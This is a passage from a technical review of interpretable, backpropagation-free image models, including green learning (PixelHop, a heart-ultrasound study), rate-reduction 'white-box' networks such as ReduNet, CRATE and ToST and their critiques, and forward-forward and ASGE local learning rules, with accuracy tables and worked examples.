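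Wang and colleagues also tested a compressed version that replaces the 512 features with 200 mixtures, each drawing on all the divisions. In a system that used LNT on every image, this raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 74.80% to 75.68% with fewer parameters. However, it lost the clearest part of the method, because the mixtures no longer correspond to particular divisions of the classes.

An undated post by USC MCL, Kuo's laboratory, describes using labels earlier, to build the convolution filters by linear discriminant analysis, which looks for directions that separate the classes. This could address the problem of faint but important patterns, though the laboratory gives no accuracy figures.

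### Results on small photographs

Most of the group's results for photographs are on CIFAR-10. The group compares its methods with LeNet-5, a digit classifier from 1998, which it enlarged to handle colour.

| System | Year of result | Top-1 accuracy | Parameters | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged LeNet-5 | 2019 | 68.72% | 395,006 | the network's last layer |
| PixelHop | 2019 | 71.37% | not given | support vector machine |
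| PixelHop+ | 2019 | 72.66% | not given | support vector machine |
| PixelHop++, large | 2020 | 66.81% | 115,623 | linear regression |
| PixelHop++, small | 2020 | 64.75% | 62,150 | linear regression |
| E-PixelHop | 2021 | 76.18% | not given | boosted trees |
| PixelHop++ features with LNT | 2023 | 76.28% | about 1.4 million, without the first stage | boosted trees |

PixelHop was the first of these systems to abandon the layout of a network. An earlier design by the group had kept LeNet-5's layout but computed its weights in a single forward pass, and reached only 62.13% accuracy. Unlike PixelHop, PixelHop+ summarises each map by its minimum and maximum as well as its average. Chen and Kuo also found that PixelHop was 13.4 percentage points more accurate than LeNet-5 on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images, when both had only about 460 training images.

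*E-PixelHop* (Yang, Magoulianitis and Kuo, 2021) gained accuracy by adding steps to the classification decision. The system classifies every position at several hops, smooths the results so that neighbouring positions agree, and combines them. It then chooses between the two most likely classes, using classifiers trained separately for each of the 45 pairs of classes. This second stage raised accuracy from 73.72% to 76.18%. Much of the earlier gain came from using eight altered versions of each image, such as crops and mirror images. Without them, the first stage scored 68.69%, nearly identical to LeNet-5's score.

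LeNet-5 was also a weak baseline by 2021. E-PixelHop scored about 13 points lower than the early convolutional networks that Krizhevsky reports, which also trained on altered copies of the images. Two years later, a model by Wang and colleagues scored only 0.1 points higher than E-PixelHop, with more than three times as many parameters as the enlarged LeNet-5.

USC MCL has continued to work on classification. In an undated post, the laboratory describes new pooling methods for LNT and says that accuracy still needs to improve, but gives no figures. Yang and colleagues left CIFAR-100 and ImageNet for future work. Kuo and Madni conceded in 2022 that green learning had no competitive solution to many problems that deep learning handles well.

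Another comparison in Kuo and Madni's overview, on rating the quality of ordinary camera photographs, suggests that prior training accounts for much of the gap. The green system's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.673 with human ratings, about the same as the 0.671 of a network trained from scratch. A network first trained on other images reached 0.859, but it took up 104.7 megabytes, compared with 1.9 for the green system.

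### A test on heart ultrasound

The strongest recent result comes from medicine, where labelled images are scarce and small models are useful. *Interpretable and backpropagation-free Green Learning for efficient multi-task echocardiographic segmentation and classification* (Kao, Yang and colleagues, January 2026) applies the approach to ultrasound videos of the heart. The system outlines the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber. It also classifies each patient's ejection fraction, the share of the chamber's blood that leaves with each beat, as above 50%, 40–50% or below 40%.

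The data came from EchoNet-Dynamic, a public collection of 10,030 videos, each from a different patient. The researchers extended the patches into the time dimension and used four hops, keeping at least 99% of the energy at each, which left 1,232 of 17,082 possible filters. The system uses boosted trees both to outline the ventricle and to choose the class. For the outline, it first estimates how much of each block of a coarse grid lies inside the ventricle, then corrects the errors at finer and finer resolution. For the class, it summarises the maps from all four hops as 3,697 features.

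Kao and colleagues trained four deep networks for comparison, with the same inputs and data split. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on each of the three classes, so each class counts equally. The Dice score is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the sum of their areas, and a perfect match scores 1.

| System | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Dice score | Parameters |
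|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D V-Net | 79.1% | 51.8% | 0.891 | 45.61 million |
| 3D UNETR | 84.8% | 56.4% | 0.860 | 10.47 million |
| 3D U-Net | 90.5% | 71.9% | 0.885 | 16.32 million |
| 3D nnU-Net | 93.3% | 74.6% | 0.901 | 49.08 million |
| Green learning | 94.3% | 80.8% | 0.912 | 1.13 million |

The classification result is weaker than it looks. The training classes are very uneven, with 482 cases above 50%, 60 in the middle class and 79 below 40%, so a system that always chose the first class would be right for 78% of these cases. The green system scored 89.5%, below nnU-Net, before the researchers used oversampling to enlarge the middle class from 60 to 480 cases, and 94.3% afterward. They do not mention oversampling for the networks.

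The number of test cases is also unclear. The 482, 60 and 79 cases add up to 621, although the stated training set has 7,465 videos. The stated test set has 1,288, but no whole number of correct answers out of 1,288 gives the reported accuracy of 94.29%. All the reported accuracies are possible with a test set of 105 cases. If that was the real number, green learning got one more patient right than nnU-Net, 99 compared with 98.

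The outlines are better evidence. The green system had a higher Dice score than each network, by a statistically significant margin, with less than a ninth of the parameters of any of them. However, Kao and colleagues did not run any foundation models, large models trained on broad data for many uses. They cite a Dice score of 0.911 for variants of one such model, SAM, nearly the same as their own 0.912. They argue that the scores are not directly comparable because such models may rely on outside training data or user prompts. That is fair, but a hospital choosing a system would still want to know which works better. All the data also came from a single source, and the researchers call for tests at other hospitals.

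Training the green system used 4.97 kilowatt-hours, about half as much as nnU-Net but only 1% less than UNETR. Kuo's group has since applied the method to low-dose CT scans in *A Green Learning Approach to LDCT Image Restoration* (Wang, Wu and Kuo, February 2026).

### How much a person can follow

Green learning can reasonably be called transparent in how it learns, at least in its first two stages. For any Saab filter, an engineer can identify the patches it came from, the calculation that produced it and the share of energy that justified keeping it. Engineers still choose the window size, the number of hops and the energy threshold by trial and error, as they do the layout of a neural network.

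In the first hop, knowing where a filter came from is often enough to know what it detects, as with the left-right filter. Later filters are harder to interpret. A second-hop filter might subtract the bottom of the left-right map from the top, which would measure whether the contrast between left and right is stronger in the upper part of a region than in the lower part. A third-hop filter compares such comparisons over a larger area, after pooling has discarded three of every four responses. The description remains exact, but it soon stops corresponding to anything a person would recognise. Wang and colleagues' system for CIFAR-10 has 1,441 filters in its third hop.

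The ultrasound study has the same difficulty. Kao and colleagues show that the most influential first-hop filter detects the edges of the chamber, while the most influential fourth-hop filter responds to change between the filled and contracted heart. The second finding is useful because ejection fraction measures that change. But the researchers kept 643 filters in the fourth hop, and the deep features contribute most to accuracy. The fourth hop alone gave 91.4%, compared with 83.8% for the first alone. Kao and colleagues call the features the explanation, but they did not test whether cardiologists could use them to understand or correct a diagnosis.

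The final classifier is a bigger obstacle. A decision tree is a series of threshold tests, such as whether feature 212 exceeds 0.4, and a person can easily follow a small one. XGBoost, which the group used for its most accurate CIFAR-10 results above, builds each new tree to correct the errors left by the earlier ones, then adds up the outputs of all the trees to make a prediction. This brings back some of the dependence that green learning was meant to remove, because a threshold in the 900th tree depends on the errors left by the previous 899.

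The classifier also has far too many trees and tests for a person to read. For their 76.28% result, Wang and colleagues list 1,500 trees with four levels of tests and 2,000 with three. Their parameter count matches exactly if each listed tree stands for ten, one per class, for a total of 35,000 trees. Even an easy image, which needs only the first set, would then go through 60,000 threshold tests. Yang and colleagues call the earlier PixelHop systems "mathematically transparent", but they are transparent only in a loose sense that also applies to any network with published weights.

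USC MCL itself accepts the objection, writing in an undated post that boosted trees "sacrifice interpretability for performance" and that their size has become a burden. Its main response is the subspace learning machine. An ordinary tree tests one feature at a time, but the version by Fu and colleagues tests a weighted combination of several features and can split the images into more than two groups at once. The resulting tree is shallower, so there are fewer steps to follow, but each step is harder to read. However, Fu and colleagues combine many such trees into forests and boosted sequences to raise accuracy, which makes the model large and hard to interpret again.

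The laboratory's newer proposal, SLMBoost, replaces the trees with linear regressions, each correcting the errors of those before it. This would make the classifier easier to read. A sum of linear models is itself linear, so if every image passes through the whole sequence, the result reduces to one weight per feature for each class. It would then also be no more flexible than ordinary linear regression on those features. The post gives no accuracy figures. PixelHop++, which used a linear final classifier, scored about two points below LeNet-5 on CIFAR-10, although it also had fewer features than the later systems.

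Another version separates the stages less. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2024) adapted the subspace learning machine to images as a soft decision tree, in which an image can follow several branches to different degrees. Once the tree's structure is final, "all parameters are globally updated", so the final value of each parameter depends on the others, much as in standard deep learning.

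## Networks derived layer by layer from a stated objective

Yi Ma, a computer scientist at the University of Hong Kong and the University of California, Berkeley, and several co-authors keep the neural network, which green learning abandons, and try to explain its form. They write down a formula for what makes a set of features good. They then take a standard method for improving the formula's value in small steps and build a network in which each layer carries out one step, a technique known as unrolled optimisation. If it succeeds, the formula determines the number of layers and the operations inside them, replacing trial and error.

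### The coding rate

The formula comes from data compression. Suppose that someone has to store a set of feature vectors and may make errors of up to about ε. Vectors that all point in one direction need few bits, and vectors that spread out in many directions need more. The coding rate estimates the number of bits per vector. Chan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *ReduNet*, define it as

R(Z) = ½ log det(I + αZZᵀ)

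Here Z is a table whose m columns are vectors of n numbers each, I is the identity matrix, and α is the scale factor n/(mε²). The determinant, det, grows with the volume that the vectors span.

For two vectors of length 1 in the plane, with a scale factor of 1, the coding rate is ½ ln det(I + ZZᵀ), where the columns of Z are the vectors. If both vectors are (1, 0), the matrix I + ZZᵀ has 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its determinant is 3 and the rate is ½ ln 3, about 0.55. If the vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the diagonal entries are both 2, so the determinant is 4 and the rate is ½ ln 4, about 0.69. For angles in between, the rate is ½ ln(4 − c²), where c is the cosine of the angle between the vectors.

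A low rate is no virtue on its own, because a network could reach it by giving every image the same features. Ma's group therefore maximises the rate reduction, which is the rate of all the vectors minus the average rate within each class:

ΔR = R(Z) − Σⱼ (mⱼ/m) R(Zⱼ)

Zⱼ holds the mⱼ vectors of class j. Four vectors of length 1, two from each of two classes, show what the formula rewards (with ε = 1):

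| Arrangement | Rate of all four | Average rate within a class | Rate reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four identical | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Each class has one vector on each axis | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Each class has an axis to itself | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.14 |

Chan and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the best arrangement puts each class in its own flat subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent), at right angles to all the others. Each class also spreads over as many directions as allowed. Training on the usual classification error can instead push all the images of a class towards a single point. When telling apples from oranges, for example, they want the features to keep shape and leaves as well as colour.

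The objective works reasonably well by itself. Chan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to maximise rate reduction and got 94.0% accuracy, compared with 93.9% using the usual loss. When they corrupted half of the training labels, accuracy was 84.3% with rate reduction and 60.3% with the usual loss. But the ResNet was as hard to interpret as before, as they acknowledged, because the objective specifies what the features should be like and not how the network computes them.

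### ReduNet: weights from a formula

ReduNet is their answer to that problem. Each layer takes one step up the gradient of the rate reduction. A vector z from class j becomes

z′ = z + η(Ez − (mⱼ/m)Cⱼz)

and the layer then rescales it to length 1. The step size is η. The matrix E = α(I + αZZᵀ)⁻¹ pushes all the vectors apart, while Cⱼ, which has the same form but uses only class j, pulls that class together.

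For example, suppose (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), which are about 37 degrees apart, belong to different classes. With ε = 1 and a step size of 0.5, the formula moves them to (1.036, −0.071) and (0.786, 0.679). After rescaling, they are about 45 degrees apart, and the rate reduction has risen from 0.057 to 0.076. Further layers would bring the angle closer to 90 degrees.

An engineer builds the network one layer at a time, calculating E and the Cⱼ from the labelled training vectors that reach the layer and then passing the vectors through it to the next. The method uses no random starting weights and sends no error signal back from the output. A person can therefore explain why each number has its value, as with the Saab transform, although here the labels are used from the first layer onward. If the engineer requires shifted copies of an image to count as equivalent, the matrices become convolutions.

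A new image has no label, so the network cannot calculate its step directly and has to estimate which class the image belongs to.

Chan and colleagues built a 30-layer ReduNet from 500 MNIST training digits. It classified 89.8% of the test digits correctly, only slightly above the 88% of a classifier with one weighted sum per class. The same architecture reached 93.2% when they trained it by backpropagation from random weights, and 97.8% when backpropagation started from the calculated weights. The comparison is uneven because backpropagation used the whole training set. Backpropagation also changed the calculated weights, so the network with 97.8% accuracy no longer has the values that the formula gave.

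The method did not become practical. *Deep Networks from the Principle of Rate Reduction* (2020), an earlier manuscript on ReduNet, expressed a strong belief that such networks could scale to real-world problems. Three years later, in a longer paper subtitled *Compression Is All There Is?*, Ma's group conceded that ReduNet had not yet been competitive on real tasks at scale. One obstacle is that every layer requires a matrix inverse, which takes a lot of computation.

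### CRATE: a derived transformer with trained weights

Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, applied the idea to the vision transformer. Their network is called CRATE, for "coding rate transformer". The vectors are now the patches of a single image, and the groups are no longer the classes. Each layer has K subspaces of its own, and a matrix Uₖ lists the directions of each one. The objective, sparse rate reduction, is to maximise

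R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z) − λ‖Z‖₀, where Rᶜ(Z) = Σₖ R(UₖᵀZ)

The first term spreads the patches out. The second, Rᶜ, is the total coding rate of the patches when projected onto the subspaces, so lowering it compresses them. The third is the number of nonzero entries in Z, weighted by λ.

Each layer has two parts. The first is a compression step meant to lower Rᶜ. After several approximations, this step takes the form of attention within each subspace. Each derived attention unit needs only a single matrix, Uₖ, whereas a unit in an ordinary transformer has two matrices for the scores and a third for the content to be mixed.

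The second part makes the features sparse:

Z′ = ReLU(Z + ηDᵀ(Z − DZ) − ηλ)

This layer replaces the two-layer block that follows attention in an ordinary transformer. It is designed to describe each patch with only a few patterns, which are the columns of a matrix D, called a dictionary. It subtracts a small constant (0.01 by default) from every feature before the ReLU, so weak features become zero.

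Unlike ReduNet, CRATE has no formula for its weights. The matrices U and D start at random and are trained by standard deep learning on the classification error. Yu and colleagues derived the architecture, meaning the operations in each layer and the matrices they share, but the sparse rate reduction plays no part in the training. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024) mention in a footnote to *Token Statistics Transformer*, a later paper from the same circle, that the objective behind an architecture can differ from the one used to train it. This distinction matters a great deal for explaining why a weight has its value.

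### Accuracy on ImageNet

Yu and colleagues trained CRATE in four sizes on ImageNet-1k, along with two ordinary vision transformers (ViT):

| Model | Parameters | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CRATE-Tiny | 6.1 million | 66.7% |
| CRATE-Small | 13.1 million | 69.2% |
| CRATE-Base | 22.8 million | 70.8% |
| CRATE-Large | 77.6 million | 71.3% |
| ViT-Tiny | 5.7 million | 71.5% |
| ViT-Small | 22.1 million | 72.4% |

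Yu and colleagues describe CRATE's performance as very close to that of ViT. This is fair for CRATE-Base, which is 1.6 points behind a ViT of about the same size, but less fair for the family as a whole, because the largest CRATE is slightly less accurate than a ViT with a thirteenth of its parameters. Yu and colleagues also used a simple training recipe for both kinds of network, and their ViT scores are low. Wu and colleagues list 79.8% for a ViT-Small of the same size. After further training on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the gap mostly closed, with CRATE-Base at 96.8% and ViT-Small at 97.2%.

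Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision*, tried to make CRATE's accuracy improve more as the model grows. They suspected that the sparsifying part, which has only an eighth of the parameters of the block it replaces, was limiting the gains. Their version, CRATE-α, changes this part in three ways. They tested the changes on a Base model that cuts images into patches 32 pixels wide and was first trained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection of labelled images. The original CRATE scored 68.5% in this setting. A dictionary with four times as many patterns added 5.3 points. A second, independent dictionary for turning the sparse description back into features added 2.0, and adding the block's input to its output added another 0.7, bringing the score to 76.5%.

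Smaller patches and a larger model helped further:

| CRATE-α model | 32-pixel patches | 14- or 16-pixel patches | 8-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 76.5% | 81.2% | 83.2% |
| Large | 80.2% | 83.9% | 85.1% |

Yang and colleagues cite 84.0% accuracy for an ordinary ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches, 2.8 points above their own Base model with the same patch size. They also trained an even larger CRATE-α on captioned images. It classified 72.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly without training on ImageNet's labels, but an ordinary ViT that they trained as an upper bound did better.

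Judging by the formulas, Yang and colleagues' changes to CRATE appear to lose some of its mathematical interpretability, although they maintain that the changes preserve it. In the original derivation, one dictionary both finds the sparse description and gives it meaning, because multiplying the description by the dictionary should return the features. When a second, independent dictionary is used for the multiplication, the result no longer has to match the features. The new block computes ReLU(ηDᵀZ − ηλ), refines the result once, multiplies it by the second dictionary and adds the input. Without the refinement, this is the ordinary transformer block with a fixed offset. Much of the improvement therefore came from moving back towards the transformer design that CRATE was supposed to replace.

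### A cheaper form of attention

The token statistics transformer (ToST), where "token" means a patch or a word, departs further from ordinary practice. Ordinary attention compares pairs of patches, so doubling the number of patches quadruples the work. Wu and colleagues replaced the coding rate with an upper bound that needs no pairwise comparisons, and derived a new layer from it.

The attention layer first estimates how strongly each patch belongs to each group. For every direction in a group's subspace, it then computes m, the average squared value of the group's patches. With a scale factor of 1, it shrinks each patch's component in that direction by a fraction proportional to 1/(1 + m). If the step size is 0.5, a direction with an average square of 9 keeps 95% of its strength, and one with an average square of 0.25 keeps 60%. The layer thus preserves the directions that a group's patches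 have in common and weakens the rest.

| Model | Parameters | ImageNet top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ToST-Tiny | 5.8 million | 67.3% |
| ToST-Small | 22.6 million | 77.9% |
| ViT-Small | 22.1 million | 79.8% |
| ToST-Medium | 68.1 million | 80.3% |
| ViT-Base | 86.6 million | 81.8% |

The closest comparison is with XCiT, an efficient transformer from which ToST takes most of its other parts. XCiT-Small scored 80.5% with 24.9 million parameters, 2.6 points more than ToST-Small, but ToST needs less time and memory when there are many patches.

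Others have continued this work. *Interpretable and Sparse Linear Attention with Decoupled Membership-Subspace Modeling via MCR2 Objective* (2026) derives another fast attention layer from rate reduction, modeling the groups' subspaces separately from which patches belong to each group. *Structured Token Statistics Transformer* (November 2026) points out that ToST's bound equals the true coding rate only if the features in each group are uncorrelated along the chosen directions. Training finds one set of directions for all images, so this isn't guaranteed for any particular image. With a tighter bound, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 86.81% rather than 86.42%, but training took longer. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could be due to chance.

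### Checking the layers against the objective

Unlike an ordinary network, a network with a stated objective can be tested by measuring whether the objective improves after each layer. Yu and colleagues did this for a trained CRATE-Small on 1,000 ImageNet images. The compression term Rᶜ and the share of nonzero features both fell from layer to layer in most cases, although the share of nonzero features rose at the last layer. An untrained network did not improve the two measures effectively, but training helped. Wu and colleagues found that the compression term also mostly fell with depth in ToST.

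The other evidence comes from attention maps, which show how strongly the network's summary of an image draws on each patch. In CRATE these maps often trace the outline of the main object, even though the network has only ever seen class labels. Yang and colleagues measured the effect with MaskCut, a method that separates objects from background using a network's features and no extra training. They scored the outlines by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100, on a standard collection of everyday scenes:

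| Model (8-pixel patches) | Average precision of outlines |
|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 0.4 |
| CRATE-Base | 1.0 |
| CRATE-α-Base | 1.1 |
| CRATE-α-Large | 1.4 |

CRATE is well ahead of ViT in relative terms, but all four scores are close to zero. The outlines are too inaccurate to be useful in practice, though the pictures in these papers make them look better than the scores suggest. Rudin's objection that saliency maps leave out what the network does with the evidence would apply even to a perfect outline.

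### The compression step that expands

In *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, Hu, Zou and Xu (2024) concluded that CRATE's attention step, which is meant to lower the coding rate, raises it.

A one-dimensional example shows the problem. Let z be the strength of the features along one direction in one subspace, with everything else zero and a scale factor of 1. The matrix in the coding rate then has only one eigenvalue other than 1, which is 1 + z², so the rate is ½ ln(1 + z²). Its derivative is z/(1 + z²), and subtracting a fraction κ of this derivative from z lowers the rate.

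In a full network the division becomes an expensive matrix inverse. Yu and colleagues avoided it by replacing 1/(1 + z²) with 1 − z², the first two terms of its series. The derivative becomes z − z³, and the step should be

z′ = z − κz + κz³

The term −κz shrinks the features and the term κz³ partly undoes this. In their derivation, Yu and colleagues keep both terms. In the layer that they actually define, and in their code, the shrinking term is missing. The layer simply adds the output of attention to its input, as ordinary transformers do, which leaves z + κz³. With z = 0.5 and κ = 0.5, the effect is as follows:

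| Update | New z | Eigenvalue (1.25 before) | Coding rate (0.112 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact step | 0.300 | 1.09 | 0.043 |
| Both terms of the approximation | 0.313 | 1.10 | 0.047 |
| Shrinking term dropped | 0.563 | 1.32 | 0.137 |
| Shrinking term dropped, sign reversed | 0.438 | 1.19 | 0.088 |

CRATE also converts the similarity scores into proportions, which this example leaves out. Hu and colleagues included that conversion when they ran 12 attention steps in a row on 196 random vectors with random subspaces, and every step raised the coding rate.

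The argument is sound for the step in isolation, but part of the rise in coding rate comes from scale. Attention averages similar patches. The shrinking term moves each patch part of the way towards that average, but without that term the layer adds the average to each patch's vector. The vectors become longer, and longer vectors have a higher coding rate whatever their directions. Chan and colleagues had warned that rates are comparable only between features of the same scale.

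For the two vectors from the ReduNet example, whose cosine is 0.8, one CRATE-style attention step with a single subspace covering the whole plane raises the coding rate from 0.61 to 1.16. Rescaling them to length 1 afterwards lowers the rate to 0.57, because the attention step has increased their cosine to 0.94. CRATE's code does normalise the features before the sparsifying part, so the two parts together may compress the patches even though the attention part alone does not. That would be a different mechanism from the one in the derivation.

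### A free matrix in place of the derived one

Yu and colleagues disclosed the second gap themselves. According to the derivation, the layer should use the matrices Uₖ a final time to convert the result of attention back into ordinary features. They instead used a new matrix that training can set freely, "for the sake of implementation simplicity". The replacement also raised accuracy. CRATE-Base reached 70.8% on ImageNet with the free matrix, compared with 63.3% with the derived one.

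Hu and colleagues argue that the free matrix sacrifices the mathematical interpretability of the model. They trained four versions of a small CRATE from scratch on the CIFAR sets to see how much each departure from the theory matters:

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Derived matrix, shrinking term dropped | 76.87% | 43.40% |
| Derived matrix, sign reversed so that the step compresses | 81.52% | 55.11% |
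| Derived matrix, transposed | 85.49% | 60.59% |
| Free matrix (CRATE as published) | 86.67% | 62.40% |

Correcting the sign helped considerably, which supports compression as a goal. But transposing the matrix (swapping its rows and columns) helped more, and this change has no basis in the theory. If the derivation explained why the network works, the versions closest to it should have been the most accurate. Hu and colleagues list this among their limitations and call for closer inspection of what each component does.

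### What training does to the objective

The full sparse rate reduction behaves better than the attention step alone. Hu and colleagues measured it with the sign reversed, so lower is better. In networks with random weights, it fell almost steadily over the first nine of 12 layers and then rose, which they take as partial confirmation of the design. However, the same pattern appeared in all four versions, including the two whose attention steps have opposite signs, so it does not establish that the attention step works as intended. Hu and colleagues suggest that the ReLU in the sparsifying part may cause some of the compression.

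Training then made the objective worse. As training went on, its value rose at every layer of every version except the last few layers of the first. Hu and colleagues propose that an untrained network compresses too much and throws away useful information, which training has to recover.

This is hard to reconcile with the finding by Yu and colleagues that training makes the layers better at compressing. However, the two groups measured slightly different things, so the results could both be correct. Yu and colleagues tracked compression and sparsity separately on ImageNet, while Hu and colleagues used CIFAR images and a combined measure that also includes the spread of all the patches, R(Z). Still, if training worsens the full objective, the network is not learning to optimise it, however its layers were derived.

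Hu and colleagues did find that the objective, sparse rate reduction, can help predict how well a model generalizes. They trained 64 CRATE models with different settings on CIFAR-10 and tested 23 measures as predictors of the gap between a model's error on training images and on new ones. Among models of the same width, sparse rate reduction had the highest rank correlation with this gap, at 0.445. The next best measure, based on how confidently a model separates the classes, had 0.415. Adding the objective to the training error also improved accuracy in all four versions, though only from 86.67% to 86.79% for CRATE as published. Hu and colleagues caution that these results cover only small models of the CRATE family.

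### Replies and repairs

Ma's group does not appear to have answered the critique directly, but the original paper already contained a partial defence. Yu and colleagues said that they had made the simplest possible choices, did not claim the design was optimal, and expected others to substitute better parts. On that view, a flawed approximation is a reason to replace one component and keep the framework.

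Some later work avoids the problem. The layer in ToST subtracts its correction, so if the step is small enough, it is a descent step on the bound from which Wu and colleagues derived it. The bound depends on the directions in each subspace being at right angles, but in practice they drop this requirement. *Towards White-Box Deep Wireless Sensing* (2025), which adapts CRATE to radio signals, keeps the shrinking term in its update.

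*Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining* (2026) addresses the mismatch between the derived objective and the trained one. It relies on the training loss to spread the features out, so one part of the stated objective now influences the weights. It keeps CRATE's approximation for the compression step. The group's textbook, *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), still presents such architectures as unrolled optimisation of the coding rate.

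### What "white-box" still covers

In their longer paper, Yu and colleagues call a network "white-box" if the motivation and structure of each layer are well understood, in the sense that the layer approximates a small improvement in a desired objective. This definition concerns the network's design, and ToST largely meets it. CRATE meets it only loosely, because its attention step omits a term required by the derivation and includes an extra matrix.

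The definition doesn't cover how the weights got their values. ReduNet before backpropagation is the only network in this family with transparency of learning, but it is also the only one that never worked at scale. In CRATE, CRATE-α and ToST, the values of the weights depend on their random initialization and on one another, as in any other transformer.

The definition also does not require anyone to know what a particular subspace represents. The theory describes it only as a set of directions shared by a group of similar patches, and does not specify which patches. To find out, Wu and colleagues had to plot the groups from the ninth layer of a trained ToST-Small over several photographs. Patches from the foreground tended to fall into the same group. Researchers who study single neurons in ordinary networks work in much the same way, but without a derivation to suggest what to look for.

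## Training each layer by its own local rule

Local learning rules are a compromise between standard deep learning and ReduNet's calculated layers. Training still starts with random weights and improves them in many small steps, but each layer has its own objective and receives no error signal from the network's output. If a layer's objective is clear and later layers don't affect its updates, a person should be able to study the layers one at a time.

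### The forward-forward algorithm

Geoffrey Hinton proposed the forward-forward algorithm in 2022. It replaces the forward and backward passes of backpropagation with two forward passes, one on a positive input and one on a negative input. For labelled images, Hinton overwrote a few pixels of each image with a code for a class. The code is correct in positive inputs and wrong in negative ones, so telling them apart requires checking whether the code matches the image.

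Each layer's goal is high "goodness" on positive inputs and low goodness on negative ones. Goodness is the sum of the layer's squared activities (the outputs of its units), G = a₁² + a₂² + … An input counts as positive if G exceeds a threshold θ. In the notation of Wu, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The Price of Locality*, the estimated probability that an input is positive is

p = σ(G − θ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

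Training reduces −log p on positive inputs and −log(1 − p) on negative ones. If a weight connects an input x to an active unit with activity a, training adds 2η(1 − p)ax to the weight after a positive input and subtracts 2ηpax after a negative one, where η is the step size.

For example, suppose a layer has a single input, x = 1, and three units with weights 1, 2 and −1. After the ReLU, the activities are 1, 2 and 0, so the goodness is 5. With a threshold of 6, the probability is 0.27. If the input is positive and the step size is 0.1, the first weight rises by 2 × 0.1 × 0.73 × 1 = 0.146 and the second by twice as much. The third unit is inactive, so its weight stays the same.

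| | Activities | Goodness | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1, 2, 0 | 5 | 0.27 |
| After an update on a positive input | 1.15, 2.29, 0 | 6.57 | 0.64 |
| After an update on a negative input | 0.95, 1.89, 0 | 4.48 | 0.18 |

The update uses only numbers from this one layer, whereas in the earlier two-weight network, the backpropagation correction to the first weight included the second weight. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) describes the method as, in effect, fitting a sequence of networks with one hidden layer each instead of a single deep network. To classify a new image, the user tries each class code and picks the one that gives the highest total goodness.

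### What the goal leaves open

Goodness is a total, so it does not specify which units should be active. Activities of 2.56, 0 and 0 would give the same goodness of 6.57 as the second row of the table. The update also preserves the two-to-one ratio between the active units, which came from their starting weights. Training on many different images changes such ratios, but the goal never specifies which pattern each unit should respond to.

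The next layer depends on exactly these ratios. Hinton rescaled each layer's activities to a fixed length before passing them on, because otherwise the next layer could reuse the previous layer's goodness without learning anything new. All three rows of the table become 0.45, 0.89 and 0 when rescaled to length 1. The next layer therefore receives only the part of the output that the goal does not determine for any single image. *Gauge-Fixing the Forward-Forward Objective* (2026) notes that neither the sum of squares nor the rescaling had been derived from a model of the activities, unlike the coding rate behind ReduNet.

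The layers are also not fully independent. They normally train at the same time, so each layer's inputs keep changing as the layers before it change. For networks that stay close to their starting weights, Wu, Liu and Chen can guarantee that a layer's error falls steadily towards the minimum if only that layer trains, but if all the layers train together, they can guarantee only that the average error gets within some distance of the minimum. A layer's final weights therefore still depend on how the earlier layers trained, through its inputs instead of an error signal. Engineers could avoid this by training one layer at a time and then fixing its weights, but they would still have to explain the features that each new layer receives.

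Wu, Liu and Chen also found that deeper layers can produce increasingly similar outputs for different images, which leaves less information for telling the classes apart. They offer this as a second reason why forward-forward training falls further behind backpropagation as networks get deeper.

### ASGE and the step to ImageNet

The original algorithm worked well on digits but not on photographs. In *Adaptive Spatial Goodness Encoding*, Gong, Staszewski and Xu (2025) list accuracies of 98.69% on MNIST and 59.00% on CIFAR-10 for a fully connected network. When they applied the algorithm to an eight-layer convolutional network, accuracy tended to fall from one layer to the next. They could locate the problem by measuring each layer's accuracy separately because each layer makes its own prediction, a practical advantage of local goals.

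Their own method, ASGE, needs no negative inputs. It divides each feature map into a grid of patches and computes each patch's goodness as the average of its squared activities. Early layers have few maps, so they get finer grids. A fixed table of random weights then turns the goodness values into one score per class. Training adjusts the layer's filters to raise the correct class's score relative to the others, without passing derivatives between layers.

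Suppose a layer has two patches with goodness 2 and 1. If the random weights are 0.5 and −0.3 for "cat" and −0.2 and 0.6 for "truck", the scores are 0.7 and 0.2. For a picture of a truck, training would make the second patch more active and the first less active. The weights are arbitrary, and each patch counts for or against every class to some degree. The layer has an exact goal, but that goal doesn't give any part of the layer a natural meaning.

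Gong and colleagues made the final prediction with a linear classifier that combined the features of all layers except the first. The VGG networks in the table, which belong to a standard family of convolutional networks, have 8 or 11 layers.

| Training method and network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, VGG8 | 91.68% | 69.11% | 46.16% |
| ASGE, VGG8 | 90.50% | 65.34% | 23.04% |
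| ASGE, VGG11 | 90.62% | 65.42% | 26.21% |
| ASGE, widened ResNet-18 | not given | not given | 51.58% |

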